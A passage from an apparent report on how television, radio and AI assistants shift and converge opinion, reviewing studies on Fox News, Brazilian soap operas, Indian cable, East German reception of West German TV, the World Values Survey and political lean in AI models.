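In its first years, Fox News had a fairly mixed audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan report that, of the people who recalled watching it in 2000, 37.5 percent called themselves Republicans and 29.4 percent Democrats. They also found a smaller effect in Republican districts, perhaps because fewer people there were left to win over. The channel may thus have brought the votes of Democratic and Republican areas slightly closer together, though the difference was clear only in comparisons within counties. The audience then became more partisan. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, about three-quarters of Fox News viewers in 2008 voted Republican, and Pew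 Research Center surveys show a similar trend. The last row of the table describes this situation.

In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people are more likely to watch a channel whose politics resemble their own, and watching it moves their politics closer to the channel's. Watching an hour a week for a year moves a viewer about 5 percent of the way to the channel's position. A conservative who watches Fox News therefore becomes more conservative, which makes Fox News more appealing, and the cycle repeats. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 voters whose opinions started with a single peak near the center. Over ten simulated years with CNN, Fox News and MSNBC all available, two new peaks developed, one at the position of Fox News and the other between those of CNN and MSNBC.

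They then ran the simulation again without the preference for like-minded news, so liberals also watched Fox News and conservatives also watched its rivals. Opinion overall moved to the right, because Fox News was further from the center than the other channels. But the distribution of opinion still had roughly one peak, and fewer people were at the extremes. In the simulation, the three channels' slants divided the public only when viewers chose channels that matched their views.

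Even so, the simulated increase in polarization was modest. Martin and Yurukoglu's index rose by about 2.5 percent over the decade, from 0.279 to 0.286, compared with a level of 0.446 in the House of Representatives of 2003 and 2004. They point out that the simulated rise is large enough to account for all of the increase among the American public over a similar period. But that increase was so small that the survey data are also consistent with no increase. The model also leaves out the possibility that some people react against a channel by moving away from its views, a reaction that would tend to divide people further.

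In an experiment, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people watch a channel they would not have chosen. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers who typically watched it for about 14 hours a week, Fortune (2022) reported. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, 92 percent of these viewers called themselves Republicans, and Broockman and Kalla offered more than 300 of the viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN. They were paid for about seven hours a week in September 2020, during the pandemic and shortly before a presidential election.

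After four weeks, the Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN knew more about Donald Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden than the others, PolitiFact reported. Some had also changed their opinions, including on COVID and voting by mail, according to TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN*. They were committed partisans, who might be expected to be the hardest to persuade. Broockman and Kalla attributed much of the difference to what each channel left out. In an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they describe "partisan coverage filtering," in which a network reports or ignores a story depending on whether it helps the network's side. Even viewers who know a channel's leaning will find this harder to allow for than a slanted tone, because they haven't heard the missing stories.

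Participants could still watch Fox News, and some recorded it to watch later, as Truth or Fiction noted. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second source to the one people prefer, which few do without being paid.

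## Entertainment television in Brazil, India and Italy

Fox News had a political slant, whereas most television is entertainment and seldom argues for a party or policy. But it regularly shows viewers how other people live. Entertainment channels reached some parts of Brazil, India and Italy before others, and economists used these differences in timing to estimate how the channels affected family size, attitudes toward women and voting.

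### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had not encouraged smaller families. The military regime wanted people to settle remote areas, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for part of the period. The share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991, and one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of the popular evening soap operas, or novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) investigated whether the novelas had contributed to the fall in births.

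Families in the novelas were very small. For the working paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) recorded details of 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Part of the reason was practical, since a plot that follows four or five families can't include many children in each. The novelas didn't promote family planning, but several of the writers, who were in trouble with the dictatorship, used their plots to criticize machismo and traditional religious values.

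Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 statistical areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments handed out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, so they had little reason to choose places where births were already falling. More developed areas still tended to get the signal first, so La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself over time and controlled for changes in wealth, schooling and medical staff.

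The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent of the average, according to the published version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). An extra 1.6 years of schooling was associated with about the same reduction. The signal accounts for about 7 percent of the total fall in fertility, so most of the fall had other causes.

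The signal reduced births mostly among women old enough to have children already. In the working paper, it lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 0.9 percentage points among women aged 25 to 34, from an average of 13.5 percent, and by 0.7 points among women aged 35 to 44, from an average of 5.7 percent. It had no clear effect on women under 25. This fits the national pattern, in which women kept having their first child at about the same age but stopped having children sooner. The effect was also larger among poorer and less educated women.

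The timing suggests that Globo caused the drop in births. In the ten years before the signal reached an area, births there followed the same trend as elsewhere, and they fell below that trend soon afterward. Areas that didn't yet have Globo but would get it by the next census showed no effect.

Census data on births don't measure opinions, and couples may have had fewer children without changing their minds about what a good family looks like. In a companion study, which The Communication Initiative summarized, the share of separated and divorced women also rose in areas with Globo's signal, but this too is a measure of behavior.

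### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV* (2007; journal version 2009), Jensen and Oster looked at attitudes directly. They used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 communities, most of them villages, in four Indian states and Delhi. Interviewers visited in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and cable television reached 21 of the communities in that time. Usually a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbors to connect. One of the most popular shows followed a rich industrial family in Mumbai. Women in such series often had jobs, ran businesses and controlled money, which few women in the villages did.

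After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife. The survey listed six reasons for beating a wife, such as neglecting the children or cooking badly, and cable reduced the number that the average woman accepted by 0.16. Women also became less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and they reported more autonomy, such as a say in household decisions and the freedom to go out without permission. Cable raised the share of women with a say in major purchases by 8 percentage points.

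Jensen and Oster calculated that cable closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between rural and urban attitudes. That is a large change for such a short time, since the average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned. Jensen and Oster argue that people watch most intently when television is new. They also found no sign that attitudes had already been shifting in the villages about to get cable.

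Women may also have learned from television which answers an interviewer would approve of. Jensen and Oster acknowledge this, but point out that births fell and girls' school enrollment rose, and both are harder to misreport than attitudes. They argue that even if only the answers changed, a new idea of the "correct" attitude is a step toward different behavior.

### The dispute over the Indian results

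In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalyzed the data and reproduced most of the original results, but questioned what those results meant.

One of the six questions about beating was about a wife who took household money and misused it, but Jensen and Oster had reported it as being about a wife whose parents failed to provide expected money or jewelry. Interviewers had not asked that dowry question because an alleged dowry murder was in the news in Tamil Nadu. About 80 percent of women in Tamil Nadu accepted misuse of money as a reason for beating in 2001, while only 3 percent had accepted the dowry reason in a national survey. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones dropped the question, the effect fell from 0.16 reasons to 0.11 and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

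They also tested a stricter measure, whether a woman rejected all six reasons for beating, and found that cable had no effect on it. The average fell because women accepted fewer reasons, not because more of them rejected all six. Among women with no education, who made up 54 percent of the sample, cable had almost no effect on either tolerance of beating or autonomy.

Their most general objection is that few villages got cable during the survey. A study this small would usually miss effects as modest as those reported, so a statistically significant result is more likely than usual to be a fluke or an overestimate. They also find the speed of the change suspicious and suggest that something else may have been changing in those villages at the same time.

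Jensen and Oster published a response when the critique first appeared in 2014, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones wrote a rejoinder. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog defended the original measure of attitudes to beating. It argued that Jensen and Oster had reported the combined index, which showed a clear effect, and so had no need to search its components for a favorable result. This is a fair defense of the index, and critics who split an index into parts get many chances to find a version that shows no effect. But it doesn't answer the criticisms about the misdescribed question, the women without education or the small number of villages. The data still suggest that cable changed what educated women said, though probably by less than Jensen and Oster estimated.

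### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s and reached some towns several years before others. It showed only light entertainment until 1985. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that early access to the channels helped Berlusconi's party in his first campaign, in 1994. Its share of the vote was about one percentage point higher in towns with early access, close to estimates of Fox News's effect, and the difference lasted for five elections. In 2013, early access was also associated with more support for the Five Star Movement, another populist party.

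Towns that had to wait got the same channels within a few years, so the comparison measures only the effect of getting them earlier. It is surprising, then, that a difference remained almost two decades later. The effect came mainly from people who were very young when the channels arrived and from the elderly, two groups who watch a lot of television. An earlier version of *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* links the lasting difference to how much of the electorate these groups made up. Elderly viewers could vote for Berlusconi as soon as he ran, while a child who was five in 1982 could first vote in a national election in 1996. As the older viewers died, the younger ones replaced them in the electorate.

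### "16 and Pregnant" and the problem of trends

The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine applied similar reasoning to *16 and Pregnant*, an American reality series, first shown on MTV in 2009, that followed pregnant teenagers through birth and the first months of motherhood. The series aired everywhere at once, so they could not compare places that received it at different times. They instead compared media markets where young people had already been watching a lot of MTV with markets where they had watched less. Teenage births fell faster in the first group, and in 2015 they concluded that the show had reduced teenage births by about 4 percent within a year and a half.

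This conclusion assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the show, teenage births would have changed at the same rate in both groups of markets. Suppose births had long been falling by 3 percent a year in the markets with many MTV viewers and by 2 percent in the others. After two years, a difference-in-differences calculation would show a reduction of about 2 percent even if nobody had watched the show.

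David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that something like this had happened. The markets differed in unemployment and in racial and ethnic makeup, and both were related to how fast teenage births were falling. When they let markets with different characteristics follow different trends, the effect disappeared. They also applied the method to years before the series existed and found an apparent effect in those years too.

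Kearney and Levine replied that their critics had reproduced every result in the original paper. They saw no sign of diverging trends between 2005 and 2010, the years they had studied, and argued that one failed test in an earlier period did not rule out a distinct break when the show began. They also reported that the result held in nearly all of the alternative calculations. A break at that point would be evidence that the show had an effect. But unemployment was also rising sharply in 2009, much more in some markets than in others, so the timing alone can't establish whether the show was the cause.

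The Brazilian study is less open to this objection. Globo arrived in different areas in different years, and La Ferrara and colleagues could check the ten years before each arrival. Jensen and Oster had only three rounds of interviews, so they could check just one earlier interval, and only for villages that got cable late in the survey.

### How entertainment could change values

Viewers may take characters as role models, and the most vivid evidence of this in Brazil comes from children's names. La Ferrara and colleagues compared the 20 most popular names in each area among children born in 1994 with the names of that year's main novela characters, which were often unusual. At least one name matched in 33 percent of areas with Globo's signal and in 8.5 percent of areas without it. This comparison is weaker than the one for births, because few areas still lacked the signal by 1994 and those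 were probably not typical. Parents may also choose a character's name because they like it, without seeing the character as a role model.

The characters' ages provide better evidence. Globo's signal reduced the chance of a birth by 0.45 percentage points for most women, but by 0.75 points for women within four years of the age of a leading female character in the previous year's novelas. A steady decline in births can't easily explain this difference, because the characters' ages rose and fell from year to year. The effect was also about twice as large after years in which a leading female character had risen in society.

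La Ferrara and colleagues also compared Globo with SBT, a rival network that relied on imported shows, including Mexican and American soap operas. They found no significant effect of SBT on births and suggest that viewers identified less with foreign characters. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because in areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect was a reduction of 0.4 points with a standard error almost as large. SBT may have had no effect there, or one as large as Globo's.

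Television may also influence viewers by showing them that others live differently, even if the viewers don't want to copy anyone in particular. Jensen and Oster favor this explanation for India. In their account, villagers with cable no longer judge what is normal only by what their neighbors do. They report that cable had its largest effects where attitudes toward women had been worst, and so where the programs differed most from local life. They call this evidence suggestive. Some of the pattern could be chance, because a village that scores unusually badly in one survey will tend to score better in the next.

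Knowledge of this kind can also reach people without a television. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that women's autonomy rose even in households without a set. Many of these women watched elsewhere, and others may have picked up new ideas in conversation. Why women without education barely changed is harder to explain. In villages with cable, 83 percent of the uneducated women with a set at home watched at least once a week, so most of them had seen the same way of life on screen. Seeing it may not change much for a woman who has little prospect of a job or an income of her own.

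In Italy, Durante and colleagues found that people exposed to entertainment television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and they argue that this left them more open to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. Hours of light entertainment may have replaced reading, schoolwork or time with other people, an explanation that doesn't depend on what the programs showed about how to live. Gentzkow's account of falling turnout in the United States also rests on what people gave up to watch television.

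This can't be the whole explanation, because the elderly were also affected, and they had finished school long before Mediaset arrived. They may have formed a habit of watching Berlusconi's channels and so seen more of the news that those channels later broadcast. An effect caused by viewing habits should fade when people change channels, whereas one caused by a loss of skills in childhood could last a lifetime.

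### Convergence between places and within them

The Italian evidence shows no movement toward a metropolitan norm. The early channels had no political position for viewers to adopt, and the measured change was a shift toward one party. Towns that received the channels earlier moved away from those that received them later, at least compared with what would otherwise have happened. The effect also differed by age, which could have brought the generations in a town closer together or pushed them further apart, depending on their previous political views.

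Most Brazilian novelas portrayed the urban middle class of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, whose families were smaller, and viewers elsewhere moved toward having smaller families too. But developed areas, where families were already smaller, tended to get Globo first, so its spread probably widened regional differences in family size for a while. If the effect was equal everywhere, then once every area had Globo, those differences would have been the same as without it.

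The effect was larger for less educated women. According to the working paper's estimates, Globo reduced the yearly chance of a birth by 1.4 percentage points for a woman with no schooling. The effect shrank by about 0.2 points with each year of school and disappeared at around eight years. Less educated women had more children to begin with, so this pattern would have narrowed the gap in births between social classes. However, if births were falling fastest among less educated women everywhere, the estimates could attribute part of that wider trend to Globo.

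If Jensen and Oster are right, Indian villages also moved toward urban attitudes, but the pattern by education was the reverse. Cable reduced the number of reasons women accepted for a husband to beat his wife by 0.32 among those with some education and by only 0.06 among those with none. Educated women already accepted fewer reasons, so the gap between the two groups grew by about a quarter of a reason. Villages could have become more like cities on average while the women in them came to disagree more.

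The results on complete rejection of beating suggest instead that some women's views moved closer together. If the share of women who accepted no reason for beating stayed the same while the average number of accepted reasons fell, women who had accepted several reasons must have moved closer to those who accepted none. None of the economists calculated how these opposing changes affected the overall spread of opinion. The Indian survey data would allow that calculation, because the survey recorded each woman's answers in every round.

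## Broadcasts across borders in Germany and Croatia, and values across countries

The entertainment channels in Brazil, India and Italy mostly showed viewers life in their own country. For media to make different societies more alike, content from one society has to change minds in another. Two natural experiments, in communist East Germany and in Croatian villages near Serbia, tested whether foreign broadcasts do this, and in both, some political attitudes moved away from those in the broadcasting country. International surveys also record whether countries' values grew more alike while global media expanded.

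### West German television in East Germany

Transmitters along the border and in West Berlin carried West Germany's two public channels into most of East Germany. About a tenth of the population couldn't receive them because they lived too far away or in valleys where mountains blocked the signal. The largest area without reception was the district of Dresden, in the Elbe valley, which East Germans nicknamed the "valley of the clueless."

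After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, youth squads of East Germany's ruling party tore down hundreds of rooftop antennas, but the campaigns were so unpopular that the regime soon gave them up. By the 1980s, between 85 and 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television. They needed no translation, and the two halves of the country had very similar cultures, so foreign television was more likely to draw two societies together here than almost anywhere else.

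Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a once-secret survey from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Wall fell. An East German research institute gave anonymous questionnaires to 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. In Dresden, 68 percent of those who answered the question said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

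Viewers and nonviewers supported the regime about equally, but people who disliked it may have been more eager to watch. So Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden with the other districts instead. They divided the difference in opinion by the difference in the share of people who watched, which was about two-thirds. This instrumental-variables method estimates the effect on people who watched only because their district had a signal.

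Young East Germans who could receive West German television were more supportive of the East German regime than those who could not. Television raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, or between a quarter and a third of an SD. That is far more than the shift of 0.01 SD in policy views that Ash, Galletta and colleagues found for Fox News, but the two figures reflect very different amounts of exposure. The Fox News figure compares slightly better and worse channel numbers, while most of the young East Germans had grown up either with West German television or without it.

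Viewers didn't feel closer to West Germany either. Their attachment to it was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, although this difference could be due to chance.

Kern and Hainmueller's main explanation is escapism. East Germans watched mostly for entertainment, and a few hours of it each evening made a dull life easier to bear. Television raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A weaker possibility is that news about unemployment and crime in the West made East Germany look better by comparison.

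According to state archives, residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally installed a satellite dish, and when the authorities ordered them to remove it, the mayor and local party officials objected. They reported that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. Local officials had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but data from the rest of the district are consistent with their report. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without reception had 6.0 new applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. These figures are some evidence of real discontent, because applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted.

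The Weissenberg case also suggests that people around Dresden may have resented going without West German television because they knew that most of the country had it. The comparison would then partly measure that resentment, which would not exist in a country where nobody had the channels.

The evidence is also limited because the survey covered only young people and no survey from before television shows whether Dresden already differed. But the communists' vote share there in the 1946 state elections was close to average, and East Germans moved so rarely that few could have done so for better reception. Kern and Hainmueller also found a positive effect when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that mostly lacked reception, though they had only 167 respondents there.

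During the crisis of 1989, West German television may have stopped helping East Germans tolerate the regime. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) found that the regime's disinformation that year caused a political backlash among East Germans who could check it against West German television. But Kern concluded that West German television did not help spur the protests, as The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reported.

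### What people bought and believed after reunification

After Germany reunified in 1990, East Germans could buy the products they had seen on West German television. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) used household spending records from 1993 and 1998 to test whether former viewers spent differently. They calculated each municipality's signal strength from transmitter locations and terrain.

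Former viewers spent and saved about as much in total as people from areas without a signal, but they bought different things. In 1993, they spent 1.5 percent more on a category of goods for each extra minute of daily advertising it had received on West German television in the 1980s. By 1998 the difference had disappeared. People around Dresden had received the same channels since 1990, so the two groups had been watching the same advertisements for eight years.

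Other economists used the same geography to study beliefs and family life:

- **Effort and luck.** Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that West German television made East Germans more inclined to believe that success in life depends on effort and not luck. The difference seems to have lasted for up to ten years after reunification, longer than the effect on shopping.
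- **Family size.** Access to the channels lowered fertility, according to Bönisch and Hyll (2022), in *Television and fertility*. Western programs favored families with one child or none, so this result resembles the one from Brazil.
- **Foreigners.** East German television showed few foreign programs, while West German television showed them regularly. Hartmann reports in a dissertation that people who had received the Western channels were less xenophobic, and that this difference persisted.
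- **Material aspirations.** *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations* found that people who watched more television wanted more material goods. Bursztyn and Cantoni's finding on total spending suggests that these wishes did not lead people to spend more overall.

In the 1980s, West German television affected what East Germans thought about money, children and success, but it did not make them feel attached to West Germany or turn them against their own government. Even on economic questions, its influence was limited. Although nine-tenths of East Germans had been able to watch West German television for decades, a large gap remained between former East and West Germans in their views on redistribution and the role of the state. Bursztyn and Cantoni cite an estimate by the economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln that this gap would take one to two generations to close.

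### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Croatia and Serbia fought from 1991 to 1995, as Yugoslavia broke apart. In the following decade, Serbian public radio still promoted Serbian nationalism, and its signal reached some villages on the Croatian side of the border. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs in Serbia, but Croats could easily understand them. They listened mostly for the nonpolitical content, according to *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014).

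For the working paper *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) visited 139 villages with a portable radio and picked up Serbian public radio in 16 of them. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties' share of the vote was 2.3 percentage points higher in those villages than in otherwise similar ones, a large difference given that their average share was about 7 percent. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also about twice as common on public buildings there.

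The persuasion rate was only about 3 to 4 percent, which is low for a media study. The effect still mattered politically because many people listened and few had previously supported these parties. The rate is a rough estimate because it relies on a street survey of 70 people to estimate how many listened.

Only 16 villages received the signal, so the result could reflect something else about those villages. Hilltop villages, for example, might get better reception and also be more nationalist. But reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on the vote. Adding controls for distance from the border, population and wartime events barely changed the estimate.

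A laboratory experiment also supports the idea that the content caused the hostility. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly divided 80 Croatian students into three groups, which listened to 15 minutes of news and songs. One group heard only Croatian radio. Another heard some material from Serbian public radio, and the third heard some from B92, a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude toward Croats. Both Serbian mixes made students colder toward Serbs, with a stronger effect from the public-radio mix. Neither changed how students felt about Hungarians or Bosnians.

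The difference between the two stations suggests that Croats reacted to Serbian nationalism, not just to a reminder of their former enemy. But the public-radio mix included a song about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. The experiment therefore shows how hostile content affects people with recent memories of a war, but it is weaker evidence about foreign media in general.

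### How foreign content can push societies apart

In Campante and Hojman's model of American television, people's opinions move part of the way toward what they watch. The Croatian listeners' opinions moved away from what they heard, and that change in direction is enough to make societies diverge instead of converge. Suppose the average opinion is 40 in one society and 60 in another, and people in the second society listen to a station from the first whose position is 20. If they move a tenth of the way toward the station, their average falls to 56 and the gap between the societies shrinks from 20 points to 16. If they move the same distance away, their average rises to 64 and the gap grows to 24.

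Opinions within the audience's society can also move further apart if the content attracts some people and repels others. This may have happened in Croatia. The moderate nationalist party lost votes where Serbian radio was available, while in some comparisons the Social Democrats, the main party most neutral toward Serbia, gained votes.

East Germans, by contrast, liked what they watched. Most of the programs had no political message, and enjoying them seems to have helped the East German government. Foreign content can therefore leave two societies as far apart politically as before, or further apart, even when the audience enjoys it and copies the way of life it shows.

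### The firewall argument

Critics of global media, by contrast, have long expected repeated exposure to CNN International, MTV and Hollywood to gradually wear down local values, as Norris and Inglehart describe in *The Persistence of Cultural Diversity Despite Cosmopolitanism*. In this view, religious faith, marriage and respect for traditional authority would be most at risk in conservative societies.

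Norris and Inglehart (2009), in *Cosmopolitan Communications*, argue that people have exaggerated this threat because a series of "firewalls" protects national cultures. Some barriers keep the content out. Governments restrict foreign media, many people can't afford access, and audiences often prefer programs from their own country or region. Other barriers are in the minds of the audience, who judge what they see by values they learned early in life. (An assistant that expressed different values in different languages would leave some of these barriers standing.)

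The argument is compatible with foreign media having some effect. *Pippa Norris on globalization and communication* (Zuckerman 2009) summarizes a talk in which Norris reported that more communication across borders goes with more trust in outsiders and less nationalism. This is a correlation, and countries that are open to foreign media also differ from closed ones in wealth, education and politics.

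East Germany is a useful test because most of the outer barriers to West German television were absent. Almost everyone who could receive it watched it, and it was in their own language. Loyalty to the East German state still lasted until 1989, as the firewall argument would predict, but beliefs about effort and the number of children people had changed. Early values seem to have protected some attitudes better than others. Croatia fits the argument less well, since the broadcasts reached people and changed their behavior, though they did not move people toward the broadcaster's side.

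### Four decades of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has run since 1981. Seventy-six countries took part at least twice between then and 2022, with about 406,000 respondents in total. Forty questions about values, on topics such as religion, divorce and what children should learn at home, appeared in all seven rounds.

One way to measure the distance between societies is to put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculate each country's average, and take the standard deviation of these averages in each round. If it rises, countries are moving apart. Every country counts equally, so a small one affects the result as much as China does. A second measure is how far each country's averages are from the median country's.

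Both measures rose. The distance between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. It increased by 141 percent for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. Views on divorce, suicide and abortion also diverged strongly. The main split was between rich Western countries, which became more permissive, and the rest of the world.

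| Question | Countries | Earlier averages | Gap | Later averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children (%) | Australia, Pakistan | 39, 32 | 7 | 18, 49 | 31 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.30 |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, and the gap between them grew only because acceptance rose more in Canada. In both places it rose by about half of its starting level, so they did not diverge in proportional terms. As with difference-in-differences, whether two societies diverge can depend on the scale used to measure the change.

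The divergence doesn't seem to result simply from later rounds including a wider variety of societies. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s. But there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s, and across all countries the divergence on the most contested questions leveled off in the last three rounds.

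Disagreement among citizens of the same country showed no general trend, growing in some countries and shrinking in others. But countries whose citizens agreed more with each other tended to differ more from the rest of the world.

### The evidence for convergence

The best evidence that some countries' values did converge is regional. In the first round of the survey, a country's values were only weakly linked to its neighbors' (a standardized coefficient of 0.16). By the seventh round, the link was about twice as strong (0.35), even after accounting for similarities in wealth and religion. The early figure is unreliable because it is based on only 11 countries, compared with 52 in the last round. Other research using the survey has found that the values of European Union members grew more alike and further from those of Central Asian countries.

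This regional pattern is compatible with media influence, because people often prefer programs from nearby countries. But neighbors also trade with each other, move across each other's borders and, in Europe, share laws.

Evidence of worldwide convergence is weaker. Kaasa and Minkov compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s and found a general shift toward values typical of rich, individualist Western societies. But countries can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, and on many of the questions about personal freedom, the countries that were already most permissive moved most.

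### What the long record can't settle

The survey has no comparison group of countries without global media, so it can't show what would have happened in their absence. Suppose rising wealth and political change alone would have widened the gap between two countries by 12 points, and shared films and television narrowed it by 3. The survey would record a divergence of 9 points, even though media had made the countries more alike than they would otherwise have been. If media had instead provoked a backlash that widened the gap by 3 points, and the other forces had widened it by only 6, the survey would record the same 9 points.

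Rising incomes were associated with more permissive values in Western countries but mostly not elsewhere. Countries with similar religions had more similar values, and some governments presented national tradition as a defense against the West. An index of globalization did not predict how distinctive a country's values were, but this is only indirect evidence about media, because the index also covers trade and other ties between countries.

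The record shows that if global media made values more alike across countries between 1981 and 2022, the effect was too weak to outweigh everything that drove them apart, at least on sex, family and personal freedom. Divergence had already slowed before most people had heard of AI assistants, so a lack of further divergence in rounds after 2022 would not be evidence that assistants had stopped countries from moving apart.

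## What AI assistants say about moral and political questions

AI assistants write a new answer for each user, unlike a television network, which sends every viewer the same program. They can therefore make opinion more alike only to the extent that their answers are similar. Answers could differ between assistants, between countries or languages, and between users of the same assistant. Researchers have measured all of these differences, though usually by sending questions to the language models behind the assistants rather than by looking at what ordinary users see.

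### How far assistants differ from each other

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times compared the most popular assistants on 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Each assistant discussed each topic several times with simulated users, the news site Hvylya reported. Half of these users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas that reflected real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to assistants using YouGov data on which assistants Democrats and Republicans prefer.

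All the assistants moved users toward more moderate views on average. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them toward positions left of center, by similar amounts, while Grok moved them toward positions right of center. Most people who talked to Grok therefore moved right, but hard-line conservatives moved left. This moderating effect persisted when the assistant knew the user's politics.

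A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable." All the users were simulated, so the result depends on whether they change their minds as real people do. Anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move toward the middle, so random change could account for some of the apparent moderation among hard-liners.

If the finding is right, Grok's different position would weaken convergence but not prevent it. Suppose a society has two camps of equal size whose opinions average 40 and 60, with a total variance of 400, and everyone moves a tenth of the way toward their assistant's position. If everyone uses a single assistant at 50, the variance falls to 324. If there are two assistants, one at 40 and one at 60, it falls to 325 when people choose between them at random, and to 343 when each camp chooses the assistant closer to its own average.

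*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), by a Swedish team, examined writing help instead of conversation. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues from Swedish politics. They scored each text from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favor) and compared each model's averages with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. Five of the models usually scored near the middle and favored no party, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. On one issue, it averaged −0.46 while the other models averaged +0.83.

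This measure can make a cautious model look centrist. Every party had to be for or against each issue, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be roughly equally far from all of them, and GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. But Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that when the Washington Post tested models on American political questions, the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly all of them with left-leaning arguments only. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers, and even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. The two tests used different countries, tasks and scoring, so both may be correct, and no single test can settle where an assistant stands.

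### The variety of claims

Assistants could also make people more alike by giving them the same facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims in models' answers are. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about". A language model then split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

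Counting distinct claims would give too much weight to rare ones, so Wright and colleagues borrowed a measure that ecologists use for species:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of all claims that fall into a given group. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim makes up 85 percent of the total and the other three 5 percent each, the score is only 1.8.

The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search on the same topics. GPT-5 was thus about 16 percent less varied than the search. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), gives this figure as 18.7 percent, which is actually how much more varied the search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample captured less of what was available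 to find than the GPT-5 sample did.

More encouragingly, the variety of claims has risen since late 2022 in three of the four model families that Wright and colleagues tested, and it rose further when models could draw on web pages. Larger models, however, made less varied claims than smaller ones. The comparison may also overstate the variety people get from search engines, since few people read 40 pages on a topic. Varied claims also don't necessarily mean varied opinions, because an assistant could offer hundreds of different facts that all favored one side.

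### Makers and countries

Models from different countries disagree most visibly about political figures. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they then showed each description to the model that had written it and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favorably the description portrayed the person. Asking a model only to describe someone is closer to ordinary use than giving it a political quiz.

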